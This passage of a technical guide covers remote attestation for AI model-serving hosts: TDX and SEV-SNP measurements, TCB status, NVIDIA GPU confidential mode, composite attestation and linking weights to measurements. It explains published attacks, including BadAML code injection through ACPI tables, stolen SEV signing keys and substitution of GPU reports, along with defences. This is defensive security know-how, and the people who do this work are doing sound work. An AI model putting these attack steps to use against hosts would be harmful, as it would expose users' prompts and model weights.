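Like a malicious boot loader on a physical machine, malicious virtual firmware can record false measurements of whatever comes after it, but MRTD will not match its expected value. A policy that checks the RTMRs but not MRTD would fail to detect the malicious firmware. The evidence also includes measurements of the TDX module and its signer, as IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) sets out.

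Nothing in a normal boot writes to RTMR3, so operators can use it to measure their own software. Phala extends it with a hash of the file that describes an application's containers. Its documentation recommends using RTMR3 to check the application, and MRTD and RTMR0 through RTMR2 to check the operating system.

### From a report to a signed quote

A TPM signs its own quotes. On an Intel server, the processor produces an unsigned report first, and a separate program signs it. The exchange goes as follows:

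1. The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the VM usually hashes the nonce together with a public key and puts the result in report data, a 64-byte field that the VM can fill as it likes.
2. The VM asks the processor for a report, which contains the measurements, version numbers and report data. The processor adds a keyed hash that can be checked only on the same machine.
3. A service on the host passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small program inside SGX, Intel's older TEE technology for single programs. The enclave checks the keyed hash and signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report is the quote.
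4. The VM sends the quote to the verifier.

The service in step 3 can run in the host's operating system, where a hostile operator has full control. That operator can refuse to pass on the report, but forging a quote is much harder because SGX prevents host software from accessing the signing key.

To check the signature, the verifier follows a certificate chain. Intel issues a certificate for the platform's provisioning certification key (PCK), and the PCK certifies the enclave's attestation key (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that before Intel can issue the PCK certificate, the owner must register the server at its first boot by sending Intel a file about all its processors. The owner must register it again after adding or swapping a processor, so a healthy host can fail attestation after a routine repair if somebody forgets.

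### TCB status

A quote with a valid signature may still come from a processor whose firmware has a known security hole. The verifier must therefore check the state of the trusted computing base (TCB), here the processor, its firmware and Intel's software. Each component has a security version number, and Intel publishes a list of TCB levels, each with a status. The verifier finds the highest level that the platform meets in every component.

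Suppose UpToDate requires at least version 5 of one component and version 3 of another, and OutOfDate requires at least versions 4 and 2. A platform with versions 5 and 2 does not meet the UpToDate requirement for the second component, so its status is OutOfDate.

| Status | Meaning | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Latest patches, no known advisories apply | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Latest patches, but software in the VM must work around a flaw | Accept if the approved image has the workaround |
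| ConfigurationNeeded | Latest patches, but the platform's settings may leave it exposed | Look up the advisory |
| OutOfDate | Missing patches | Refuse, or allow a short period for updating |
| Revoked | Intel no longer vouches for the platform | Refuse |

The verification code of Oasis, a blockchain platform, also handles two combined status values for machines that need new settings and something else. Intel's own verification service returns the status along with the numbers of the relevant security advisories. A hook needs those numbers because a fully patched machine can still have the status SWHardeningNeeded, which its owner can't clear by installing anything. A rule that accepts only UpToDate could therefore shut out every host of a certain model on the day Intel publishes an advisory.

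The verifier must also keep its copies of the version list, the revocation lists and related files current. Intel requires production users to cache these files instead of fetching them for every check, and a cached copy expires 30 days after download. Until then, a verifier can continue to report UpToDate for a platform that Intel has since downgraded. An operator who wants to react faster can refresh the cache daily.

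### What AMD SEV-SNP measures

AMD puts the whole initial state of the VM into one launch measurement. The Secure Processor adds the VM's memory page by page. In slightly simplified form, each page changes the running value *D* like this:

new *D* = SHA-384(*D* ‖ SHA-384(page) ‖ address ‖ type ‖ permissions)

The address is part of the input to the measurement, so loading the same code at a different address gives a different measurement. The input also includes the initial state of the virtual processors, so an image can need one reference value for a VM with 32 virtual processors and another for a VM with 64.

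In the basic setup, the measurement covers only the virtual firmware, not the kernel that starts next. Eisoldt and colleagues describe a fix called measured direct boot. QEMU, the program on the host that creates the VM, hashes the kernel, its command line and the initrd, and writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware. During boot, the firmware hashes the files it receives and compares the results with the table. If a hostile operator writes the hashes of a malicious kernel into the table, the launch measurement changes, because the table is part of the measured memory.

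Linux's dm-verity feature checks every block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. If the command line contains the hash at the top of the tree, the launch measurement indirectly covers every file on the disk. This suits a serving host well because the operator can build a single image with all the software and replace the whole image for an update. Outsiders can recompute the measurement only if the build is reproducible to the last byte. Asad and colleagues warn that a timestamp in one program is enough to change the measurement.

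SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the RTMRs, so an operator who wants to record software that starts later must either use a virtual TPM inside the VM or put the information in report data.

### The fields of an SEV-SNP report

The Secure Processor signs its reports itself, without a quoting enclave. Software in the VM requests a report over an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor can block the request but can't read or change it. These are the fields that matter most to a registration hook:

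| Field | Contents | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Hash of the VM's initial state | Equals a reference value |
| Report data | 64 bytes from the VM | Matches the nonce and public key |
| Host data | Bytes supplied by the hypervisor at launch | Equals the expected value, if the fleet uses the field |
| Guest policy | Rules fixed at launch, including the debug flag | Debug is off |
| Platform information | State of some hardware protections | Required protections are on |
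| Chip identifier | Number unique to the processor | Appears in the inventory |
| TCB versions | Versions of firmware and microcode | At or above the minimum |

Host data is useful when software inside the VM also relies on it, even though the hypervisor fills this field and a hostile operator may control the hypervisor. In Azure's confidential containers, the field holds the hash of a policy that lists which containers may run. An agent in the VM hashes the policy it receives and compares the result with the field. The operator can supply a different policy, but the verifier will see a different hash.

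The debug flag is meant for developers, and when it is on, the host can have the VM's memory decrypted. The report still has a valid signature and the correct launch measurement, so a hook that checks only those would admit a host whose operator can read every prompt. TDX has a similar flag, which Intel's verification service includes in its results.

The platform information includes a bit that shows whether ciphertext hiding is active. On processors without this feature, the hypervisor can watch how the encrypted memory changes and sometimes infer what the VM is doing. Another bit shows whether the firmware checked at boot for memory aliases, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory.

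### A signing key for each firmware version

AMD's first versions of SEV signed reports with one permanent key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known vulnerability, steal the key and use it to forge reports that listed the newest firmware. SEV-SNP replaced the permanent key with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which is different for every combination of a chip and its firmware versions.

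Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, called Milan, derives the key. Each chip contains a secret root seed *r*. For firmware with security version *v*, between 0 and 255, the processor calculates

*s*(*v*) = H applied 255 − *v* times to *r*

so version 9 takes 246 hashes and version 8 takes 247. Hashing *s*(9) once more gives *s*(8), but nobody knows a practical way to go from *s*(8) back to *s*(9). An attacker who breaks version 8 can obtain the keys for version 8 and everything before it, but not for version 9. The processor repeats the calculation for three layers (the Secure Processor's boot loader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode), with the output of one layer as the seed for the next. The final key therefore depends on all three versions.

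All of this assumes that the root seed stays secret, but Shen and Qin extracted it from a Milan chip. Even if the seed is safe, an attacker can install version 8, steal its key and forge reports with valid signatures, as long as they give the version as 8. A hook that verifies reports therefore has to set a minimum version and raise it when AMD fixes a serious flaw. For example, researchers from Google found a way to load malicious microcode, which could have removed the protection of a confidential VM. AMD released new microcode and made the fix visible to attestation, so that a VM can confirm it is in place.

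The report gives several TCB versions. The one to compare with the minimum is the reported TCB, which determined the signing key. It can be older than the running firmware because AMD needs time after an update to publish certificates for the new keys. Raising a hook's minimum too early will make it reject hosts that have already installed the fix.

AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key for the processor family, the intermediate key certifies the VCEK, and the VCEK signs the report. The verifier uses the chip identifier and the TCB version to download the right VCEK certificate from AMD. It should have its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false root and a false certificate chain.

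Some clouds, including Amazon's AWS, use a different signing key, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), which AMD issues to a cloud company instead of deriving it from one chip. A VLEK signature still proves that the processor is a genuine AMD one, but its certificate leaves out the chip identifier, so the operator can't match the host against a list of known processors.

### BadAML

A launch measurement covers what the VM contains when it starts. The host also passes data to the VM during boot, and some of that data is executable. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used this to run their own code inside confidential VMs running Linux and Windows, without changing the attestation result.

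The attack goes through the ACPI tables. QEMU generates these for each VM based on its memory size, processor count and attached devices, and the virtual firmware passes them to the kernel. Some tables contain small programs, written in AML, that the kernel runs while it sets up the hardware. The kernel has little reason to restrict the tables on a physical machine, where they come from the manufacturer, but in a confidential VM they come from the host that the VM is supposed to be protected from. The kernel still runs their programs with access to all of the VM's private memory.

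*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) explains the published Linux attack and reproduces the technique on Contrast, a product for running containers in confidential VMs. In the original attack, an AML program edits a start-up script in the initrd after the firmware has loaded it, which gives the attacker a command line with full administrator rights. The kernel and initrd were genuine when the firmware measured them, so the VM still passes attestation. On an AI host, the attacker could then read prompts or change model weights.

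On TDX, the usual virtual firmware measures the tables into RTMR0, but the launch measurement of SEV-SNP doesn't cover them. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reproduces the security advisory for Contrast, which lists its SEV-SNP versions as affected and its TDX version as safe. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10.

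On TDX, the protection works only if the verifier compares RTMR0 with a reference value. The tables differ with every combination of memory, processors and devices, so the operator needs many reference values, and somebody has to inspect the tables behind each one. This work is much easier for a fleet in which every host has the same configuration than for a cloud company with hundreds of VM sizes. Operators may be tempted to avoid it by leaving RTMR0 out of the policy, but that would remove the protection.

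On AMD, a virtual TPM could measure the ACPI tables. Meyer reports that AMD recommends either doing this or removing dangerous content from the tables, but that the open-source virtual TPM AMD points to wasn't ready for production in July 2026. Switching ACPI off would also stop the attack, but a server with GPUs can't do this because the VM would no longer recognise additional processors or PCI devices.

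The remaining option is to restrict AML. Takekoshi and colleagues built a sandbox that lets AML programs reach unencrypted memory, which the host can access anyway, but blocks them from private memory. It stopped the attack in all 18 configurations they tested from four cloud companies. The sandbox made each memory access by an AML program take 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but this hardly matters because most of these accesses happen during boot. Contrast adopted the same approach, and Bertrand Foing has proposed a similar guard for the main Linux kernel.

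The sandbox defence is in the kernel, so a verifier on AMD has to know which kernel is running. Measured direct boot provides this information. If the launch measurement covers only the firmware, an operator can start an old kernel without the sandbox and then attack it.

### Azure's paravisor and Google's direct quotes

On rented machines, the cloud company decides which parts of this evidence a customer can get. Microsoft's Azure puts an extra layer of software, a paravisor, inside the confidential VM, between the hardware and the customer's operating system. Eisoldt and colleagues studied the AMD version, which works like this:

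1. At launch, the Secure Processor measures the paravisor and the firmware.
2. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM. It requests a hardware report and fills report data with a hash that covers the public half of the virtual TPM's attestation key. It then stores the report.
3. The customer's system boots, and the virtual TPM's PCRs record the boot as on a physical server.
4. A verifier sends a nonce and receives a quote from the virtual TPM together with the stored report.

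The hardware attests to the paravisor, which in turn attests to the customer's system. The verifier first checks AMD's signature on the report, then checks that the report data matches the attestation key, and finally uses that key to check the quote.

Eisoldt and colleagues object that the hardware report isn't fresh, because the customer can't put a nonce in it. The quote does contain a nonce, so the verifier gets current PCR values, but its information about the processor's firmware dates from when the VM started. Their more serious objection is that the source code of the paravisor and the firmware was closed when they did their analysis in early 2025, so nobody outside Microsoft could recompute the measurement or establish what the measured code did. Microsoft was developing an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, but hadn't yet put it into the service.

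On Google Cloud, a TDX VM can request a quote directly and fill in the report data itself. Suzaki compared TDX quotes from Google Cloud and Azure. Google's had values in RTMR0 through RTMR2 and zeros in RTMR3. Azure's had zeros in all four, and Azure didn't provide the event log for them. On Azure, a verifier therefore has to use the virtual TPM to check the kernel, and can't look in RTMR0 for signs of BadAML. A hook written for Google would either reject every Azure host or, if it skips empty registers, accept them without checking their kernels.

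Google's design also requires some trust in Google. The virtual firmware fills RTMR0, and its source code was closed when Eisoldt and colleagues examined it. A customer could compare MRTD with a value that Google publishes, but couldn't rebuild the firmware to confirm that value. AWS's firmware was open source and anyone could reproduce its launch measurement, but that measurement didn't cover the operating system.

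The three companies' confidential VMs are still useful for most fleets, although Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that the products are, strictly speaking, superfluous because the customer must still trust the company providing them. To read a customer's data in one of these VMs, the cloud company would have to put malicious code in its own firmware or paravisor, or tamper with the customer's image. On an ordinary VM, a single dishonest administrator or an intruder in the hypervisor can read the data. The paper's conclusion does hold for a customer mainly worried about the cloud company itself, for instance because a government could order it to hand over data. Such a customer would do better to rent whole physical servers and supply reproducible firmware.

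### Choosing between a TPM and a confidential VM

Both kinds of evidence can be relayed from another machine unless the hook links them to the network connection. They differ a good deal in what other protection they provide against the four threats to a fleet.

| Threat | Host with only a TPM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Factory certificates can link the host to a serial number | The signature proves a genuine processor; AMD's chip identifier can link it to an inventory |
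| Altered server | Reveals changes to measured boot software; misses later changes in memory | Reveals changes to the VM's measured software; keeps altered host software out of the VM's memory |
| Hostile operator | Almost no protection | Strong protection against host software; little against physical attacks |
| Wrong model | Detectable only if the host measures the weights | Detectable only if the VM measures the weights |

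Against a hostile operator, the confidential VM's advantage depends on current firmware and on the approved image. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some recent processors that lets a host administrator redirect certain memory accesses and possibly tamper with a VM. The image must not let the operator log in, and it must not write prompts to an unencrypted log. The attestation report also does not show who has physical control of the processor, which takes a separate signed statement called a custody endorsement.

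A TPM is a reasonable choice for an operator who owns the servers, controls access to the building and trusts the administrators. The likely problems there are tampered firmware, missed updates and incorrectly rebuilt machines, and a TPM can reveal many of these on hardware the operator already has. A confidential VM is better when another company runs the host, or when the operator has promised users that its own staff can't read their prompts.

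An operator with its own data centre and sensitive data has good reason to use both a confidential VM and the host's TPM. An SEV-SNP or TDX report covers the processor's firmware and the VM, but not the host's operating system or most of its other firmware. The VM may be safe from an attacker who has compromised those parts, but the attacker can still shut it down, watch its timing or wait for a new processor flaw to exploit. A quote from the host's TPM can alert the operator to many such intrusions. Public cloud customers usually can't get that quote and have to rely on the confidential VM alone.

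## Collecting evidence from the GPUs

A CPU quote covers the confidential VM, but a model server does most of its computation on GPUs, outside the VM's memory. The weights are in the GPUs' own memory, and the serving program sends each prompt there as a list of numbers. The GPUs then compute intermediate values called activations and store some of them until the reply is finished.

On an ordinary GPU, an administrator of the host can read and change all of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's memory and control registers appear to the host as ranges of addresses. Data also crosses the PCIe connection between processor and GPU, where someone with physical access can attach a recording device. A VM could therefore pass every CPU check and still send its users' prompts to an unprotected GPU. An attacker in control of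 the host could also alter the weights, much as Eclypsium's researchers did, without touching the VM.

### How the GPU keeps the host out

NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. In this mode, a firewall inside the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU also closes the baseboard management controller's paths to user data, so a backdoor in that controller couldn't read prompts from the GPU directly.

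The VM and the GPU exchange data through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both can access. The host can access it too, so the sender encrypts everything before putting it there. The encryption method, AES-GCM, lets the receiver detect altered data. Both sides also count messages, so an old message fails to decrypt if an attacker resends it.

The keys come from a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). When the VM starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it does a key exchange with the GPU's firmware, which gives both sides a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different channels and directions.

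An administrator can switch off confidential mode from the host, but the change takes effect only after a reset, which destroys the keys and wipes the memory. The more realistic danger is that the host never had the mode on, which the GPU's evidence is meant to reveal.

### From the fused key to a signed report

Gu and colleagues describe how an H100 produces its evidence and how a verifier checks it. In outline:

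1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU and issues a certificate for the public half.
2. At power-on, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. It also derives an attestation key from measurements of its hardware security settings, and certifies this key with the burned-in one.
3. The driver in the VM sets up the SPDM session.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report, signed with the attestation key, that has 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.
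5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root. It asks NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for the driver and another for the VBIOS. These are signed files of accepted measurements. It checks the signatures and compares each measurement in the report with the accepted values.

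The signature check in step 2 can let through an old version with a known flaw, as can a policy that accepts kernels by their signer. The later steps let a verifier reject such a version if NVIDIA has withdrawn its approval or the fleet operator sets a minimum version.

A match with the manifest shows that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA released. Outsiders can't audit what that firmware does, because the kernel driver is the only part of the system with public source code. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal processors generates the report, since NVIDIA's patents name one and an NVIDIA presentation suggests another.

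After a successful check, software in the VM can switch the GPU to a ready state, in which it accepts computing jobs. A registration hook shouldn't treat the ready state as proof, because the VM's software sets it. The hook needs the signed report or a verifier's signed result.

### NVIDIA's remote service or a local verifier

The fleet operator can send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA runs NRAS in an attested enclave. The operator can instead use a local verifier, which performs the same checks in software the operator controls.

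The local verifier still gets its reference manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA, according to Intel (2026), whose attestation service can use either option. It avoids a call to NRAS for every attestation, but it can't complete the standard procedure on a network without internet access. Using NVIDIA's service also reduces privacy, since NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities.

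NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends NRAS, the company's remote service. This is sensible for a customer who would otherwise run the verifier on the machine being checked, because an attacker who controls the host's VM can make a verifier inside it report success. A fleet operator can avoid this problem by running the local verifier alongside the registration hook, on a machine that the host's owner doesn't control. This is probably about as secure as NRAS, as long as the operator keeps the verifier up to date.

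In the newer token format that Intel describes, one field gives the overall result for up to eight GPUs, and each GPU has a separate entry. The entry includes the GPU's identity, its firmware versions, whether the nonce matched and whether debugging was off. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so a server with eight GPUs could submit seven good reports and leave out an unprotected one. A hook should therefore count the entries and check that the identities are all different.

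### Protection in each mode

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, this traffic passes through switch chips called NVSwitches. NVIDIA protects the traffic better in some GPU generations than in others.

| Mode | GPUs in one VM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | None over NVLink |
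| Protected PCIe, Hopper | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Multi-GPU, Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

For Hopper, NVIDIA created Protected PCIe, a mode that treats the NVLink connections as trusted, because having the GPU's copy engine encrypt all NVLink traffic would slow some workloads down. In this mode, all the GPUs in the server must go to the same VM, so no other customer shares the connections. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* extends the checks to the NVSwitches and how they connect to the GPUs.

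The remaining danger is an attacker with physical access. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that such an attacker could capture NVLink data, but would need a hard-to-get analyser and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The risk is small for servers in the operator's own building, but greater for rented servers because their owner has unlimited time with them.

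Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in its NVLink connections, but software support came later than the chips. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get NVLink working in an eight-GPU confidential VM until a later driver release, and a user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. An operator therefore has to check the driver version as well as the GPU model.

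Blackwell also lets several confidential VMs share one server. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which host software can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two VMs with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. However, neither VM could get evidence about the host software that sets up the groups or the routes it had programmed into the NVSwitches. Encryption should keep misrouted traffic unreadable, but a customer still depends on the host to set up the groups and routes correctly.

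Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100 does, although they didn't test one. Yin and Wang write that a firewall protects the memory without encryption. They rely partly on Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 and partly on the B300's nearly unchanged computing speed, which fast encryption hardware might also explain. Encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who opens the GPU package and probes the connections inside, which the threat model excludes. An operator worried about this attack would need confirmation from NVIDIA before relying on encrypted GPU memory.

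### The state of Rubin

The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from a server to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, and according to VentureBeat it encrypts every connection between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the Vera CPUs also have confidential computing features. NVIDIA can therefore supply both the CPU and GPU parts of the TEE. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists hardware attestation among the rack's features.

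It is less clear how mature that attestation is. In a June 2026 talk summary, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one system. They also named the problem of binding separate parts together so that an attacker can't relay evidence or substitute a component. Intel's June 2026 list of validated GPUs included the H100 and the B200 but no Rubin model. An operator should test the whole procedure on a real rack before requiring Rubin evidence for registration.

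### Tying the GPUs to the VM

Composite attestation means evaluating a server's CPU and GPU evidence together. Intel recommends this over checking GPU evidence alone, because a GPU depends on the confidential VM to manage its work and the data it receives. Intel's service checks the TDX quote, has NRAS or the local verifier check the GPU reports, and puts both results into one signed token.

A token with valid CPU and GPU results doesn't prove that the GPUs belong to the VM. Suppose a dishonest partner owns two machines. Machine A has eight GPUs in confidential mode. Machine B has a genuine confidential VM, but its GPUs are unprotected. When B tries to register, the partner passes the nonce to A and collects eight valid GPU reports, which B submits with its own valid CPU quote. Every signature is genuine and every nonce matches, but B's unprotected GPUs will handle the prompts. Intel's design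 allows for a GPU on a remote server, so a verifier can't assume that both kinds of evidence came from one machine.

Nesting the GPU evidence inside the CPU quote makes this substitution much harder:

1. The verifier sends a nonce *n*.
2. An agent, a small program in the VM, passes *n* to the attached GPUs and collects their reports *R*₁ to *R*₈.
3. The agent computes *g* = H(*R*₁ ‖ … ‖ *R*₈). It puts H(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ *g*) into report data, where *pk* is the host's public key, and requests a CPU quote.
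4. The host submits the quote, the eight reports and *pk*.
5. The verifier checks the quote, recomputes both hashes and compares the result with report data. It then checks each GPU report as usual.

If the partner swaps in machine A's reports after step 3, the hashes no longer match. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version deployed for the Targon network that embeds the GPU evidence and other details in the quote's user data field. That field is too small for even one full report, so a system like this has to store a hash there instead.

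The hash shows that software in this VM requested a quote covering these reports, but not where the software got them. If the partner can run their own program in machine B's VM, that program can hash machine A's reports and request a valid quote. The verifier therefore has to confirm from the VM's measurements that an approved agent and driver were running, and that they accept reports only from GPUs at the other end of their encrypted sessions. The image also has to stop anyone else from requesting quotes with report data they choose. Nesting doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge the CPU quote.

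Newer hardware could make part of this link itself. Under the TDISP standard, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates a device and passes its evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the device, the device can access the VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. This requires support from the CPU, the GPU, the firmware and the drivers, and Yin and Wang still treated it as future work in 2026.

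### Weaknesses in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues tested H100s, with one GPU per VM, by modifying the open-source driver and watching what the host could see. They found several leaks but didn't manage to read prompts or weights.

They first read the GPU's 16 MB range of control registers four bytes at a time, as an attacker on the host might. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposure is harmless.

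The driver also sends commands to the GPU through shared memory, with encrypted contents but readable headers. An attacker can easily find the headers among many gigabytes of memory, because the table that lists their locations begins with its own address. The attacker can check memory one page at a time for a page whose first entry is its own address. A header shows how many pieces a command has, which often reveals the type of longer commands.

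Timing also leaks information. Across 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and one of the GPU's processors, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size. Another GPU component can decrypt messages but can't encrypt them, and the signals it sends back to the driver have no protection, so an attacker on the host could change them.

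These leaks don't justify rejecting the technology for most fleets. They reveal more about the GPU's activity than about what users have written, and reading GPU memory directly on an unprotected server is far easier. But the researchers could examine only part of a closed system, so their failure to reach the data is weak evidence that it can't be reached. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, and the 550 and 570 series drivers they tested are no longer current.

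### The cost in speed

An operator who requires GPU evidence also has to run the GPUs in confidential mode, which slows them down. Chrapek and colleagues compared confidential and ordinary H100 machines rented from Azure. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on a B300 server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a single eight-B200 machine with the protections on and off, and Yin and Wang ran similar tests on one B300. The last column shows how much less text the servers produced per second in confidential mode.

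| Test | Model and software | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, one H100 | Llama2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
| NVIDIA, B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B, SGLang with patches | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | 2.8–3.6% |
| Yin and Wang, one B300 | Several models, vLLM | 1.1–27.6% |

NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of its 14 configurations lost 2% or less. All the Blackwell figures come from companies with an interest in confidential computing: NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. Yin and Wang nevertheless published the largest losses. They ran each of their main benchmarks only once, so small differences between their results mean little.

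The range is wide because confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic but slows data transfers and instructions to the GPU. In Yin and Wang's test, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Transfers from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds for starting one task, up from 3.5. In an artificial test with about 181 tasks for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, but only 4% longer when the program recorded all the tasks in advance and started them together.

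Serving software written for ordinary GPUs can therefore perform badly. On one GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 35 to 39% with an unmodified version of SGLang and under 1% with patches and recorded tasks. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, turning off a scheduling feature of vLLM reduced the loss from about 21% to 9%. The feature is meant to overlap data transfers with other work, but confidential mode makes the transfers run one at a time.

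Starting a host can also take longer, which affects how quickly a fleet can replace a failed one. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a B300 in confidential mode with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for that mode. Attestation itself doesn't delay individual requests.

An operator may not need a GPU for a small model. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama2 7B on Intel CPUs inside TDX. With short prompts and few simultaneous requests, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as the CPUs for the same amount of text. The GPU matched the CPUs' cost at 128 simultaneous requests, and at fewer when prompts were longer. A CPU-only host needs no GPU evidence, so its registration check is much simpler.

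### TPUs, Trainium and other accelerators

NVIDIA's certificates, manifests and services cover only NVIDIA's hardware, so a fleet that uses Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips would need equivalent evidence from those companies. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's TEE as the only accelerator TEE then arriving on a large scale. Gu and colleagues wrote that researchers had also worked on TEEs for other kinds of AI chip, often with more freedom to change the hardware. Neither paper examines TPUs or Trainium, and both are too old to show what Google and Amazon offer now.

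An operator considering these chips should ask whether each one has its own signing key and whether its report covers both the firmware and the settings that keep the host out. The operator should also ask whether a customer can verify the report independently, since Google and Amazon both design these chips and rent them out. Without a signed report from the accelerator, a confidential VM's quote covers only the CPU side of the server, and the customer has to trust the cloud company with the weights and prompts in the accelerator's memory.

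## Linking the evidence to the model and serving software

A host can pass every check on its TPM, confidential VM and GPUs and still serve the wrong model. Those checks cover firmware, the kernel, start-up files and drivers. The host usually loads the weights later, from a separate disk or a download, because operators don't want to rebuild a huge system image for every new model. A host that loads last month's weights would therefore have the same boot measurements as one that loads this month's.

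### From the kernel to the weights

The next link after the kernel is the root file system, which holds the system's programs. If it is read-only, a dm-verity root hash on the kernel's command line covers every program on it.

The serving program usually comes in a container image. Operators often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but anyone who controls the image store can move the tag to a different image. A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, always refers to the same image. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how the open-source project Confidential Containers lists the permitted digests in a policy and puts the policy's hash in the hardware report, as on Azure. The verifier compares the launch measurement, the policy hash and the image digest with its reference values. It needs the launch measurement because a modified policy engine could ignore the policy.

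The policy can also accept any image with a valid signature from the operator's own team. As with signed kernels, this makes updates easier but also allows old versions. An operator can require both a valid signature and a matching digest to verify who released the image and which release it is.

In Imamura's example, an open-source server inside a confidential VM hashes the model weights as it loads them, then records the digest in report data, a runtime register such as RTMR3, or an IMA log.

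### Why the verifier can believe the digest

The processor signs the digest but doesn't calculate it. A program on the host does, and the host is the machine under suspicion. The verifier can still believe the digest if it checks the rest of the chain first. On a TDX server, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The signature is valid, so a genuine processor reported these register values.
2. MRTD matches, so the VM started with the approved firmware, which measures the next program honestly.
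3. RTMR1 and RTMR2 match, so the approved kernel started with the approved command line.
4. The command line contains the root hash, so the loader on the disk is the approved one.
5. The approved loader hashes the weights that it passes to the GPUs and records the result before it accepts requests.
6. The digest in RTMR3 is therefore the digest of the loaded weights.

An attacker could write a loader that always records the expected digest. But the new loader would change the disk's root hash, which would change the command line and RTMR2. A hook that checked only RTMR3 would not detect the new loader.

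Step 5 depends on how the loader works. If the loader hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads the file again to load it, a hostile operator can swap the file between the two reads. The loader should instead copy the weights into the VM's protected memory, hash that copy and use it. Alternatively, the operator can put the weights on a dm-verity disk, where the kernel checks each block whenever it reads it from the disk.

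Step 6 also assumes that nobody else can write to RTMR3. Someone with a command line inside the VM could record the expected digest and then start a different model. The approved image therefore has to prevent logins and stop other programs from writing to the register.

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's Private Inference, which processes messages in AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, and found 28 issues. Eight were serious enough to let an attacker bypass the service's privacy guarantees. The first lesson in its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is never to trust data the measurement doesn't cover.

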